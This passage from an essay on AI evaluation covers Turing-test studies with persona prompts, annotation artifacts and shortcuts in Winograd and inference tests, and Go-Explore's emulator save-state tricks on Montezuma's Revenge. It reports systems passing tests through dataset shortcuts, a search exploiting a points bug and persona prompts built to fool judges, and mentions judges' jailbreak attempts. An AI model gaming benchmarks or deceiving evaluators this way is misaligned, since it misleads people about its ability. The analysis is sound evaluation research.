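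The model does make some difference, though. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by only 18. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the difference between those gains at 5 to 33 points, so it is probably real. If only the wording of the prompt mattered, the two models should have gained about the same. A persona prompt also leaves far more to the program than the older characters did. Weizenbaum and Colby had to write the rules and templates behind every reply, while GPT-4.5 generated its replies from a description of the persona.

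Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't win only by superficial tricks, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it faces. That doesn't follow if the judges go by superficial signs. The human witnesses weren't given a character to play, and the researchers concede that people might have matched the model if they had played the same persona, an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

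They also argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behavior into a model. This is a fair defense of the claim that the system passed. But somebody still had to work out what judges look for, and training would only make that work harder for outsiders to see. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt and settings, and prompts that asked for more spelling mistakes generally did better. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but are perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like."

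The pass is good evidence that language models can keep up an assigned character in open conversation much better than any earlier program could. It is weak evidence of general capability, because people supplied the strategy and GPT-3.5 may have been able to carry it out almost as well as GPT-4.

### Longer chats, harder questions and better judges

Because five-minute games are short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment for the 2026 paper with 15-minute games. Another 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance, and its lead over LLaMa, a model about a year older, was too small to mean much. Judges who exchanged more messages did no better. No games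 used the minimal prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the persona matters as much in a longer chat.

The extra time may have made little difference because judges don't use it to ask probing questions. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, people who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time and those who held the conversations were right 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These judges gained little from being able to ask their own questions, which should be a large advantage.

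Some questions seem to work better than others. In the three-party games, the most accurate judges were those who typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may simply have been more skillful. Questions can also become less useful over time. Judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time in the 2024 study, but in the 2026 study such questions were among the least effective approaches.

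The undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific judges. They asked more logic and math questions and could ask about campus life or the latest slang, but they also did better with almost every type of question. The evidence on expertise is mixed. In the 2023 study, players who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. The 2024 and 2026 studies found no consistent benefit from such knowledge. All three studies relied on participants' own reports, and none recruited specialists in AI or psychology as judges.

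The Loebner silver prize, which the Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" uses for its conversation test, is one of two well-known standards that require more than a few minutes with a casual judge. In the 2010s contests, each judge compared a program with a person for up to about 25 minutes, and a program had to fool at least half of a small panel. The rules changed, so "the type that would win" the prize does not describe one fixed procedure.

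The other is a $20,000 bet from 2002 between the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil wins if a machine passes by 2029. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, on any subject. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or follow a long argument, and these are hard to deflect with slang or a short reply.

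The small panels are a weakness of both standards. If a machine has a probability $p$ of fooling each judge independently, it fools at least two out of three with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. This is about 30% at $p=0.36$, GPT-4.5's win rate with the minimal prompt. The ranking rule in the bet makes a lucky pass less likely, as does the Metaculus question's requirement that a system pass "reliably". Jones and Bergen had hundreds of judges, so luck is much less of a concern. But those judges had at most 15 minutes, no feedback between rounds and no special training, so the results don't show how the same models would do against three determined experts with two hours each.

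## Fixed question sets: artifacts and shortcuts in Winograd and inference tests

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a better test of understanding than Turing's. One attraction was that it has an answer key and needs no judges, so a program can't pass it by playing a likeable character. By the end of 2019 a program had scored 90% on it. But fixed question sets have their own weakness, because the people who write the questions tend to leave artifacts in them.

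### The trophy and the suitcase

A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences, identical except for a word or two, in which the same pronoun refers to different nouns. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and offers the two nouns as answers, so guessing scores 50%, while people score about 92%.

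A program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, gives both twin sentences the same answer and gets one of them wrong. A program could still use word association, so Levesque ruled out sentences such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", in which "racecar" and "fast" are words that often appear together. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so the trophy sentence seems to require some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

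The twin sentences provide the first protection automatically, but the second depends on the writer noticing every association. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop the challenge, admit in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that this was harder than they expected. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at a rate of about three an hour. Researchers usually report results on a set of only 273 sentences.

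In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair and colleagues had people look for sentences that word association could solve, and found 37 among the 273 in the Winograd set. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs more often than trees, so a program can choose the roof without using any information about the fall. These sentences alone can't explain a high score, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%.

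### How writers give answers away

Test makers who need many thousands of items usually pay crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to write them. This can go wrong, as it did with tests of *natural language inference*. Each item in these tests has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For two large sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

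Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier did far better than always picking the most common label would, even though there is nothing to infer from without the premise.

| Test set | Most common label | Classifier that saw only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
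| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

To find the clues, the researchers calculated how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

This is zero if the word $w$ is no more common with the label $c$ than expected by chance, and positive if it is more common. The words with the highest values show how workers saved time. Workers contradicted a photo caption by writing that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping. They wrote neutral sentences by adding a reason or a purpose. They wrote sentences that had to be true by making the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an animal or a guitar into an instrument. They may have picked up some of these habits from the SNLI instructions, whose one example included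 "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy items, which their classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones. The best of three full inference systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. It clearly benefited from the artifacts, but 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, so it must have made some use of the premise. The hard score may even understate that ability, because the clues in those items point to the wrong label.

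Artifacts are difficult to remove from a data set. If the test makers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that the answer is one of the other two labels. Having language models write the items doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label these items from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's items did better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead gives less weight during training to items that are easy to answer from the hypothesis alone. Without this weighting, accuracy on SNLI was only 0.2 points lower. But SNLI's test items have the same artifacts, so they are poorly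 suited to measuring the benefit.

### Scores after the clues stop working

Finding an artifact in a test doesn't prove that a particular system used it. The best evidence comes from changing the items so that the clue no longer helps.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

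BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, three points below people with no training in the task. When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, its best score was still 71%. One clue was the word "not". When only one of the assumptions contained it, that assumption was correct 61% of the time.

Niven and Kao then added a second version of every item, negating the claim so that the other assumption became the right one. Each assumption was now correct in one version and incorrect in the other, so its wording alone could not predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average fell to the 50% expected from guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems right about the BERT they trained, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned from better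 data.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference systems assume a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The judge paid the actor". To test their suspicion, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs on which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it are right half the time.

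BERT had scored 84% on MultiNLI, but on the HANS items where the shortcuts fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three shortcuts. Guessing would give 50%. It got every item wrong that swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whether the shortcuts worked or failed, so people found the test difficult, but the shortcuts didn't mislead them in the same way.

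MultiNLI's training data favors the shortcut, with 2,158 examples that support its broadest version and only 261 that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the same templates as HANS, BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%. Because the training and test examples now shared templates, that score is weak evidence of a general improvement. On a separate set of sentences comparing things, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy where the shortcut fails from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So BERT could learn something better than the shortcut, but what it learned from the new examples only partly carried over to unfamiliar sentences.

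### How the Winograd test fell

The first programs built for the Winograd test failed because they were tailored too closely to published examples. At the only formal contest, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books, and the best scored 58%. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new problems.

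Language models changed this. BERT learns by predicting words hidden in ordinary text. To apply it to a pronoun problem, researchers hide the pronoun and choose the noun that BERT rates as more likely to fill the gap. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) used this method after fine-tuning BERT on similar problems. Many of these came from a set that students had written to looser rules, and six training problems in that set closely resemble test sentences. The fine-tuned model scored 72.5% on the 273 test sentences. In 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy had predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge, and the paper's first author, Vid Kocijan, was a graduate student.

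In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to make a harder version and a much bigger one. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems, each starting from a randomly chosen topic and with instructions to avoid word associations. Other workers checked that people could answer them. An algorithm called AfLite then removed problems that seemed to contain artifacts, by a method known as *adversarial filtering*:

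1. Use a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the data.
3. Discard the problems that more than 75% of the classifiers get right, up to a fixed number.
4. Repeat with the problems that remain.

The filter kept 12,282 problems, but it often removed one twin and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining problems have no twin, so they lack the safeguard that defined a Winograd schema. Some are also badly written. One mentions square tablecloths and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

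WinoGrande also worked well as training material for the test it was meant to replace. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, on WinoGrande problems and in November 2019 reported 90.1% on the 273 original sentences. Kocijan and colleagues write that a number of systems had passed 90% by 2019, but this is the only one in their main table of results that did so on the original set. The same model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande.

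| Model | Year | Fine-tuned on similar problems? | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
| BERT | 2019 | Yes, including the students' set | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Yes, on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

GPT-3's score is the most interesting here because it came within two points of RoBERTa's, even though OpenAI didn't fine-tune GPT-3 for this task. However, GPT-3's training text included some of the test questions.

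### Checks for shortcuts

Anyone with access to the items and the system can run three checks on a result like these.

- To run a *partial-input baseline*, delete a part of each item without which nobody should be able to answer, and test a model on the rest. A score clearly above chance means that the items contain artifacts. A score at chance doesn't clear the test, because some clues depend on both parts. The word-overlap shortcut in HANS, for example, is invisible to anyone who sees only the hypothesis.
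- To *swap the candidates*, exchange the two names in a sentence where either could play either role, as in a story in which Bob collapses and Carl comes to help. The right answer should change with the names. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) gives credit only if a system is right both before and after the swap. This works for 131 of the 273 sentences, and it can also expose a system that has memorized the original answer.
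- To use *pair scoring*, test the system on both twins and give a point only if it gets both right.

Pair scoring changes what counts as a good score. A system that gives both twins the same answer scores 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs, while random guessing scores 50% and 25%. If a system is right on each sentence with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it scores $p^2$ on pairs, so 90% becomes 81%. If the errors are not independent, the pair score can be as low as $2p-1$, when every error falls in a different pair, or as high as $p$, when the system always gets both twins right or both wrong.

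In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the RoBERTa system and applied pair scoring and two partial-input baselines. One baseline deletes both nouns from the sentence, and the other keeps only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large".

| Pairs answered correctly | Original Winograd set | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 79.4% | 58.5% |
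| Both nouns deleted | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 33.9% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The system scored 89.7% on single sentences from the original set and 79.4% when it had to get both sentences in a pair right. This drop isn't evidence of shortcuts, because independent errors would have produced almost the same pair score (80.5%). The percentages correspond to 28 wrong sentences and 28 failed pairs, so the system got one sentence wrong in each failed pair by giving both sentences the same answer.

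The partial-input scores are better evidence. They suggest that the expert-written set contains more artifacts than WinoGrande, and so that the filtering helped. The version with both nouns deleted may exaggerate the problem, though, because the nouns still appear as answer choices. A person told that something "doesn't fit into" something else because it is too large could use common sense to choose between a trophy and a suitcase.

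Elazar and colleagues also tested what the models had learned before fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word and compared the probabilities of the two options. Given "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ...", a model should assign a higher probability to "large" than to "small". On WinoGrande, no model got more than 20.8% of pairs right, which is below chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models perform at random and that most of the apparent progress came from fine-tuning on large sets of similar problems.

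That conclusion assumes WinoGrande is the better test. On the original schemas, RoBERTa got 47.8% of pairs right without fine-tuning, and ALBERT, another model derived from BERT, got 57.6%. Both stayed above 40% after the researchers removed the sentences that word association could solve. Elazar and colleagues discount these scores because of the artifacts in the original set, but they acknowledge that some WinoGrande sentences are unnatural, which might confuse a model that had learned only from ordinary text. The results fit better with the view that the models had learned something useful from ordinary text and that fine-tuning then added a lot.

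### What beat the test

Kocijan and colleagues blame the test. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. They think the models learned enough about language to choose the right noun without learning to reason reliably about the everyday world. They point out that language models still gave nonsensical answers elsewhere, and that systems that solved the schemas often couldn't pick the correct explanation for their answers. Several researchers suggested requiring explanations in 2013, but the organizers decided against it because they had no clear way to score them.

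Another view is that masked-word training deserves most of the credit, and WinoGrande much less. A schema is close to a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which psychologists have used since 1953 to measure how well people follow a text. BERT and RoBERTa had trained on a vast number of these exercises before fine-tuning. The scores give this view some support. In July 2019 Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 77.6% for BERT fine-tuned on WinoGrande, and four months later RoBERTa reached 90.1% with essentially the same data. RoBERTa also scored 83.1% after fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 student-written problems.

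The comparison shows that the underlying model mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show that learning to predict masked words was the reason. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and GPT-3 did nearly as well as RoBERTa, so large-scale word prediction of either kind is a more plausible explanation. RoBERTa's general training also wasn't entirely independent of the test, because its training text included a collection of web stories that other researchers had selected to match the style of Winograd schemas.

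Both views can be largely right because they concern different questions. RoBERTa's pass was weak evidence that it had common sense, since it had been trained on thousands of similar problems and the test covered only a small part of people's knowledge of the world. The pass was better evidence about the method, because much of the improvement came from training on general text, which the developers could reuse for other language tasks. Dismissing the result because of WinoGrande would have meant overlooking this, and GPT-3's score a few months later made it easier to see.

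### Newer models and repaired versions

*WinoWhat* (2025) reworded the validation set of WinoGrande, one of the repaired tests, while keeping the information and the task the same. Every model tested did worse on the new wording in every category of common sense, such as knowledge about time. A model that fully understood the originals should have done about equally well on both versions, unless the new wording was harder to read.

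The strongest model on the original items in that study was LLaMA 2 70B, from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. No scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2026 on WinoWhat or the Winograd pairs. Even for older models, scores vary with the test method. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 scored 85.2% on the original challenge, below RoBERTa's 2019 score, although GPT-4 is far more capable in general. GPT-3 scored only 67% in the same test, compared with the 88.3% that OpenAI had reported.

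If today's models pass the repaired versions, that would support the general approach behind RoBERTa, because it would show that systems developed from it can learn to understand such sentences. It wouldn't show that RoBERTa understood them in 2019. Testers would also have to rule out contamination, because the original schemas, WinoGrande's validation answers and the WinoWhat paraphrases are all public.

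One of the four conditions in the Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" is a score of 90% on WinoGrande. In 2021 a system based on Google's T5 language model scored about 91%, but only after fine-tuning on WinoGrande's own training set and other common-sense tests. The condition also doesn't require a system to get both sentences in a twin pair right, or to solve the same problem in different words.

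## Game environments: exploration methods and emulator tricks on Montezuma's Revenge

The shortcuts that helped with Winograd schemas relied on clues in the written answer choices, which video games don't have. But researchers run old games in an *emulator*, software that imitates the original console. Unlike a human player, they can save the game at any moment, return to it as often as they like, and make everything happen exactly as it did before. In November 2018 a team at Uber used these abilities to score over two million points on Montezuma's Revenge in its best runs. The previous best learning program averaged 11,347. Other researchers soon asked whether the team had solved the same problem as everyone else.

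### Why the game is hard to learn

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through an Aztec temple, climbing, jumping over hazards and collecting keys and treasure. Programs usually learn such games by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to points. This works well if points come often, but Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) explain in *Go-Explore* that Montezuma's Revenge can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards. If a reward took 100 correct choices in a row and random play got each one right half the time, only about one attempt in $10^{30}$ would succeed, so the program would almost never get a reward to learn from.

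DeepMind's first Atari system, begun in 2013, beat skilled players at many games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, according to Aeon's *Teaching an AI to beat video games still takes human imagination*. Later systems of the same general type scored at most 2,500 and never finished the first level, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience, or more than 11 years of continuous play. A standard planning method that could try moves in the emulator before choosing one also scored zero, because there were too many possible situations to search.

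### Bonuses for novelty and a human example

One remedy is *intrinsic motivation*, which gives a program bonus points for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The obvious way to measure novelty is to count visits, but exact screens seldom repeat. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the count with an estimate, the *pseudo-count*. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability $\rho$, then learns from that screen and gives it a new probability $\rho'$. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, with $\rho = N/n$ and $\rho' = (N+1)/(n+1)$, the number of earlier visits would be

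$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho} .$$

The bonus shrinks as $N$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With the bonus, the program reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, compared with two without it. The method needs no facts about the game, but it assumes that looking for new screens will eventually lead to points.

In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI avoided most of the exploration by training from a recording of one person playing well. Their backward method starts the program near the end of the recording and trains it until it scores at least as well from there as the person did. It then moves the starting point slightly earlier and repeats this until the program can play from the beginning. The program scored 74,500 points, but the method requires a person who can already solve the game and an emulator that can restart from any point in the recording.

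Random Network Distillation (RND), which OpenAI published later that year, needs neither. It uses two neural networks, one with random weights that never change and another that learns to predict the first one's output for each screen. Predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus. The best version found 22 of the 24 rooms, and occasionally all of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*. The headline is fair if RND's average score of 11,347 is compared with the 4,753 that researchers use as the human average, but experts average 34,900.

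### How Go-Explore works

The Uber team thought that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons, which they called *detachment* and *derailment*. In detachment, a program may leave a promising area half explored and have no incentive to return, because it has already used up the bonuses along the way. In derailment, a program tries to return but may fail because reinforcement learning mixes random actions into its play. If 1% of its actions are random and the route back takes 300 exact steps, it will get through without a random action only about 5% of the time.

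Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It groups similar game states into *cells*, so that the archive stays a manageable size. In the version without domain knowledge, a cell is a copy of the screen shrunk to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels. Starting with one cell in the archive, the program repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
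2. Return to that cell by loading the saved game, without taking any random actions on the way.
3. Explore by taking 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the saved game and the actions that led there. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old record.

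No neural network is involved up to this point. The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game unfolds exactly as before. In a second phase, called *robustification*, a network learns to play from the screen using the backward method, with Go-Explore's own recordings instead of a human's. Random disturbances during training force the network to react to what happens. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one recording and in all five attempts with ten.

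The search also found a sequence of actions that triggers a bug, which keeps the player in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring recording exploited this bug. The team removed those recordings before training the networks, so the bug did not inflate the reported scores.

### What sticky actions changed

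An Atari game starts the same way every time, and the same button presses always produce the same result, so researchers add randomness to their tests. The older method makes the program do nothing for up to 30 frames at the start. This changes the timing of hazards, but it allows only 31 possible starts, and everything after the start is still predictable. With *sticky actions*, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, usually with a probability of 25% at each frame. A memorized sequence with ten jumps that must each begin on an exact frame will then work only about 6% of the time. This prevents a program from passing the test by replaying a fixed sequence. If sticky actions are also used in training, the program can't rely on such sequences while learning either.

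Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported the first Go-Explore results in a blog post, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. These results used only the random start. Critics objected, and the team reported new results in two updates and a paper. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported a further set in *First return, then explore*, a preprint of an article published in Nature in 2021. All the figures below are average scores after robustification.

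| Results | Randomness | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, November 2018 | Random start | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| First update, 3 December 2018 | Sticky actions in the test only | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Second update, 12 December 2018 | Sticky actions in robustification and the test | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| Paper, January 2019 | Random start and sticky actions in both | 43,763 | 666,474 |
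| Nature preprint, 2020 | Sticky actions in both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

(The first update prints its two scores in reverse order.)

The first update is the most informative about the original networks. Sticky actions cut their score by almost half without domain knowledge and by about 85% with it, so the networks had depended heavily on the game being predictable. Robustification with sticky actions recovered most of the loss without domain knowledge and more than half of the loss with it. Both scores in the January paper were higher than in the original announcement.

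The two columns also differ in what the researchers supplied. In the version with domain knowledge, a cell records Panama Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he is carrying, all of which hand-written code extracts from the screen. Only the search uses these facts, and the final network plays from the screen alone, but they raised the average score about 15-fold in the January paper and 40-fold in the Nature preprint. The announcement led with scores that used domain knowledge and mentioned the lower figure afterwards.

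The largest scores also exaggerate how much the networks learned. All levels after the third are nearly identical, differing mainly in timing, so a network that can finish the third can usually continue. The best run in the January paper completed 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million points, far above the human record of about 1.2 million, but it did so mostly by repeating nearly the same level.

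### The dispute over saved games

On the day of the announcement, Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, argued on his blog that Uber had solved a different benchmark from the one he cared about. His main objection was to the training. Go-Explore's search relied on restoring saved games or replaying exact sequences, and the backward method also needs restarts. RND did none of this, so he thought any comparison of Go-Explore's scores with RND's needed a major caveat. He did not much mind the domain knowledge, and he correctly expected the missing sticky actions to be easy to fix.

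Irpan distinguishes between two kinds of benchmark. The first kind includes chess, Go and self-driving cars, where people accept almost any method that reaches human level because they want the task done. The second kind consists of toy problems that become trivial if a program gets even a hint about how the environment works. Researchers withhold such hints so that their methods will also work where none are available. Irpan places most reinforcement-learning benchmarks nearer the second kind, and thinks that restoring saved games rules out several of the uses researchers had in mind.

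He compares the result to that of Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 system that scored 1 million points on Ms. Pac-Man, against a human high score of 266,330. The system saved its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them when that level came up again, so it had to solve each level only once. Without this trick it scored about 25,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Go-Explore, because the Ms. Pac-Man system replayed its moves during the test. Go-Explore's final networks faced some randomness in every test, so a fixed recording would have failed. But both headline scores depended on a feature of the emulator that a player in an ordinary game, or a robot in a real building, would not have.

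Lehman and colleagues replied in their first update that many real problems have simulators, which can be made deterministic so that the same actions always have the same result. They argued that a robot built to find survivors after a disaster must cope with randomness once it is finished, but its training doesn't have to include any. Robots usually learn in simulation because learning in the real world is slow and can be dangerous. The team accepted that some systems must learn without a simulator, proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations, and acknowledged that RND still held the record for training with randomness throughout.

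That is a good defense of the method, but it narrows the headline's claim of "solved" to cases where a resettable simulator is available. The method still deserves credit beyond its use of saved games, since the planning method that scored zero also had access to the emulator.

Restoring a saved game and relying on determinism are different advantages. Go-Explore can return to a cell by replaying the actions that led there, which requires a predictable game but no saved states. On Montezuma's Revenge, this made finishing the first level 45 times slower than restoring saved states did. In other environments, relying on replay could make some places unreachable. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes exploration on a grid where the program goes back to the start every $T$ steps. If replaying the route to a cell takes $\ell$ steps, only $T-\ell$ remain for exploring, so the program can never go farther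 than $T$ steps from the start and can reach at most $2T^2+2T+1$ cells, or 20,201 if $T$ is 100. If it can restore the cell directly, the return takes no steps and it can eventually go any distance.

Irpan also doubted that robustification would always work. Suppose an archer can shoot at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. A program that searched in still air would choose the tiny one, and would then have to learn to hit it in strong, unpredictable wind, which nobody can do reliably. The Atari results suggest that this was seldom a serious problem in those games. Ecoffet and colleagues tested eleven hard games, and in seven of them the robust networks scored higher than the search had, although the comparison favors the networks because they learned from several searches at once. The networks scored lower in three games. In Gravitar the drop was 43%, but the scores alone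 don't show whether this happened because the search had found a strategy that couldn't be made reliable.

### Later versions and other uses

The Nature article also reported a version that does not restore saved games, which answered Irpan's main objection more directly. In this version, a neural network trained with randomness in the game learns to travel to whichever cell the program chooses. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about eight times the best earlier score under sticky actions. This was far below the 1.7 million of the version that restores saved games, although the score was still improving when training stopped. The new version also used domain knowledge, which RND did not have, so the result shows that returning before exploring can work without saved games, but not how much it improves on RND when neither uses domain knowledge.

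Later work also gave better evidence that the method extends to other tasks. In 2018, Go-Explore without domain knowledge had found no rewards on Pitfall, an even harder Atari game. The later version, which adjusts the size of its shrunken screens automatically, averaged 6,954 on Pitfall, slightly above the human average. It matched or beat the best earlier scores on all eleven hard games. The researchers also applied Go-Explore to a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a chosen shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and was rewarded only for success. A standard learning method found no reward in a billion frames, while the networks trained from Go-Explore's recordings succeeded in 99% of trials. A program that used novelty bonuses and the same description of the scene also failed, despite 50 times as much training, so the description alone can't explain the success. However,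 the arm was tested only in simulation, and the researchers chose what the cells recorded.

DeepMind's Agent57, which appeared at almost the same time, used novelty bonuses and no archive of saved games. It was the first system to beat a typical player on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, which showed that restoring saved games was not the only way to make progress on the hard ones. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that its tests were mostly deterministic, without sticky actions, so it did not fully settle the question about randomness. Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos* also notes that Agent57 could master only one game at a time. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for a method that works across Atari games, with new training for each, than for a general player.

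Outside games, Go-Explore fits most clearly in testing other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) uses it in adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for sequences of events that make a system fail. Relying on control over the simulator is not a drawback there, because the testers want to find failures and can replay each one exactly. Researchers were still building on the algorithm in July 2026, with TopoExplore. These uses suggest that Go-Explore is a useful search method, but they are much more modest than the rapid progress in robotics hoped for in the announcement.

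Progress on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge seems to have stopped. In February 2021, forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) predicted what the record would be two years later. Their median was 1.08 million, but the question resolved at 43,791, the score from the 2020 preprint. They may have expected the rapid gains of 2018 to continue, or researchers may have lost interest once headlines had declared the game solved, in which case the record is weak evidence of what the field could do.

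### Learning speed and the GPT-6 Astra run

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" allows a system at most 100 hours of play, or about 21.6 million frames, to learn Montezuma's Revenge. High scores don't measure how quickly a system learns. In the January 2019 paper, Go-Explore without domain knowledge needed an average of 640 million frames to finish the first level, counting only the runs that managed it. That is almost 3,000 hours of play, about 30 times the limit, before robustification. It took only about 11 hours on one machine because emulators run far faster than a console, but the limit counts hours of play, so more computing power can't make up for slow learning.

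*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, one person's tests of OpenAI's computer-using agent, treats the Montezuma condition as the main reason the question was still open, although its author considered the question "resolved in spirit". A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a 30-minute limit. In December 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2025. By November 2025 the question was still open and the estimate had moved to April 2026.

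In September 2026 Joey Krug, a user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shared a video of the model reaching level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, with the game paused while it reasoned. Astra is a general model, so if Krug's software gave it only the screen and the controls, the run would be better evidence of general capability than Go-Explore's million points, even with a much lower score. Astra has also completed the 3D puzzle game Portal, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of the puzzle games in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But Krug's video is unofficial, and to interpret it one would need the prompts, the full record of play, the number of failed attempts, and confirmation of whether Krug ever reloaded a saved game after a mistake.

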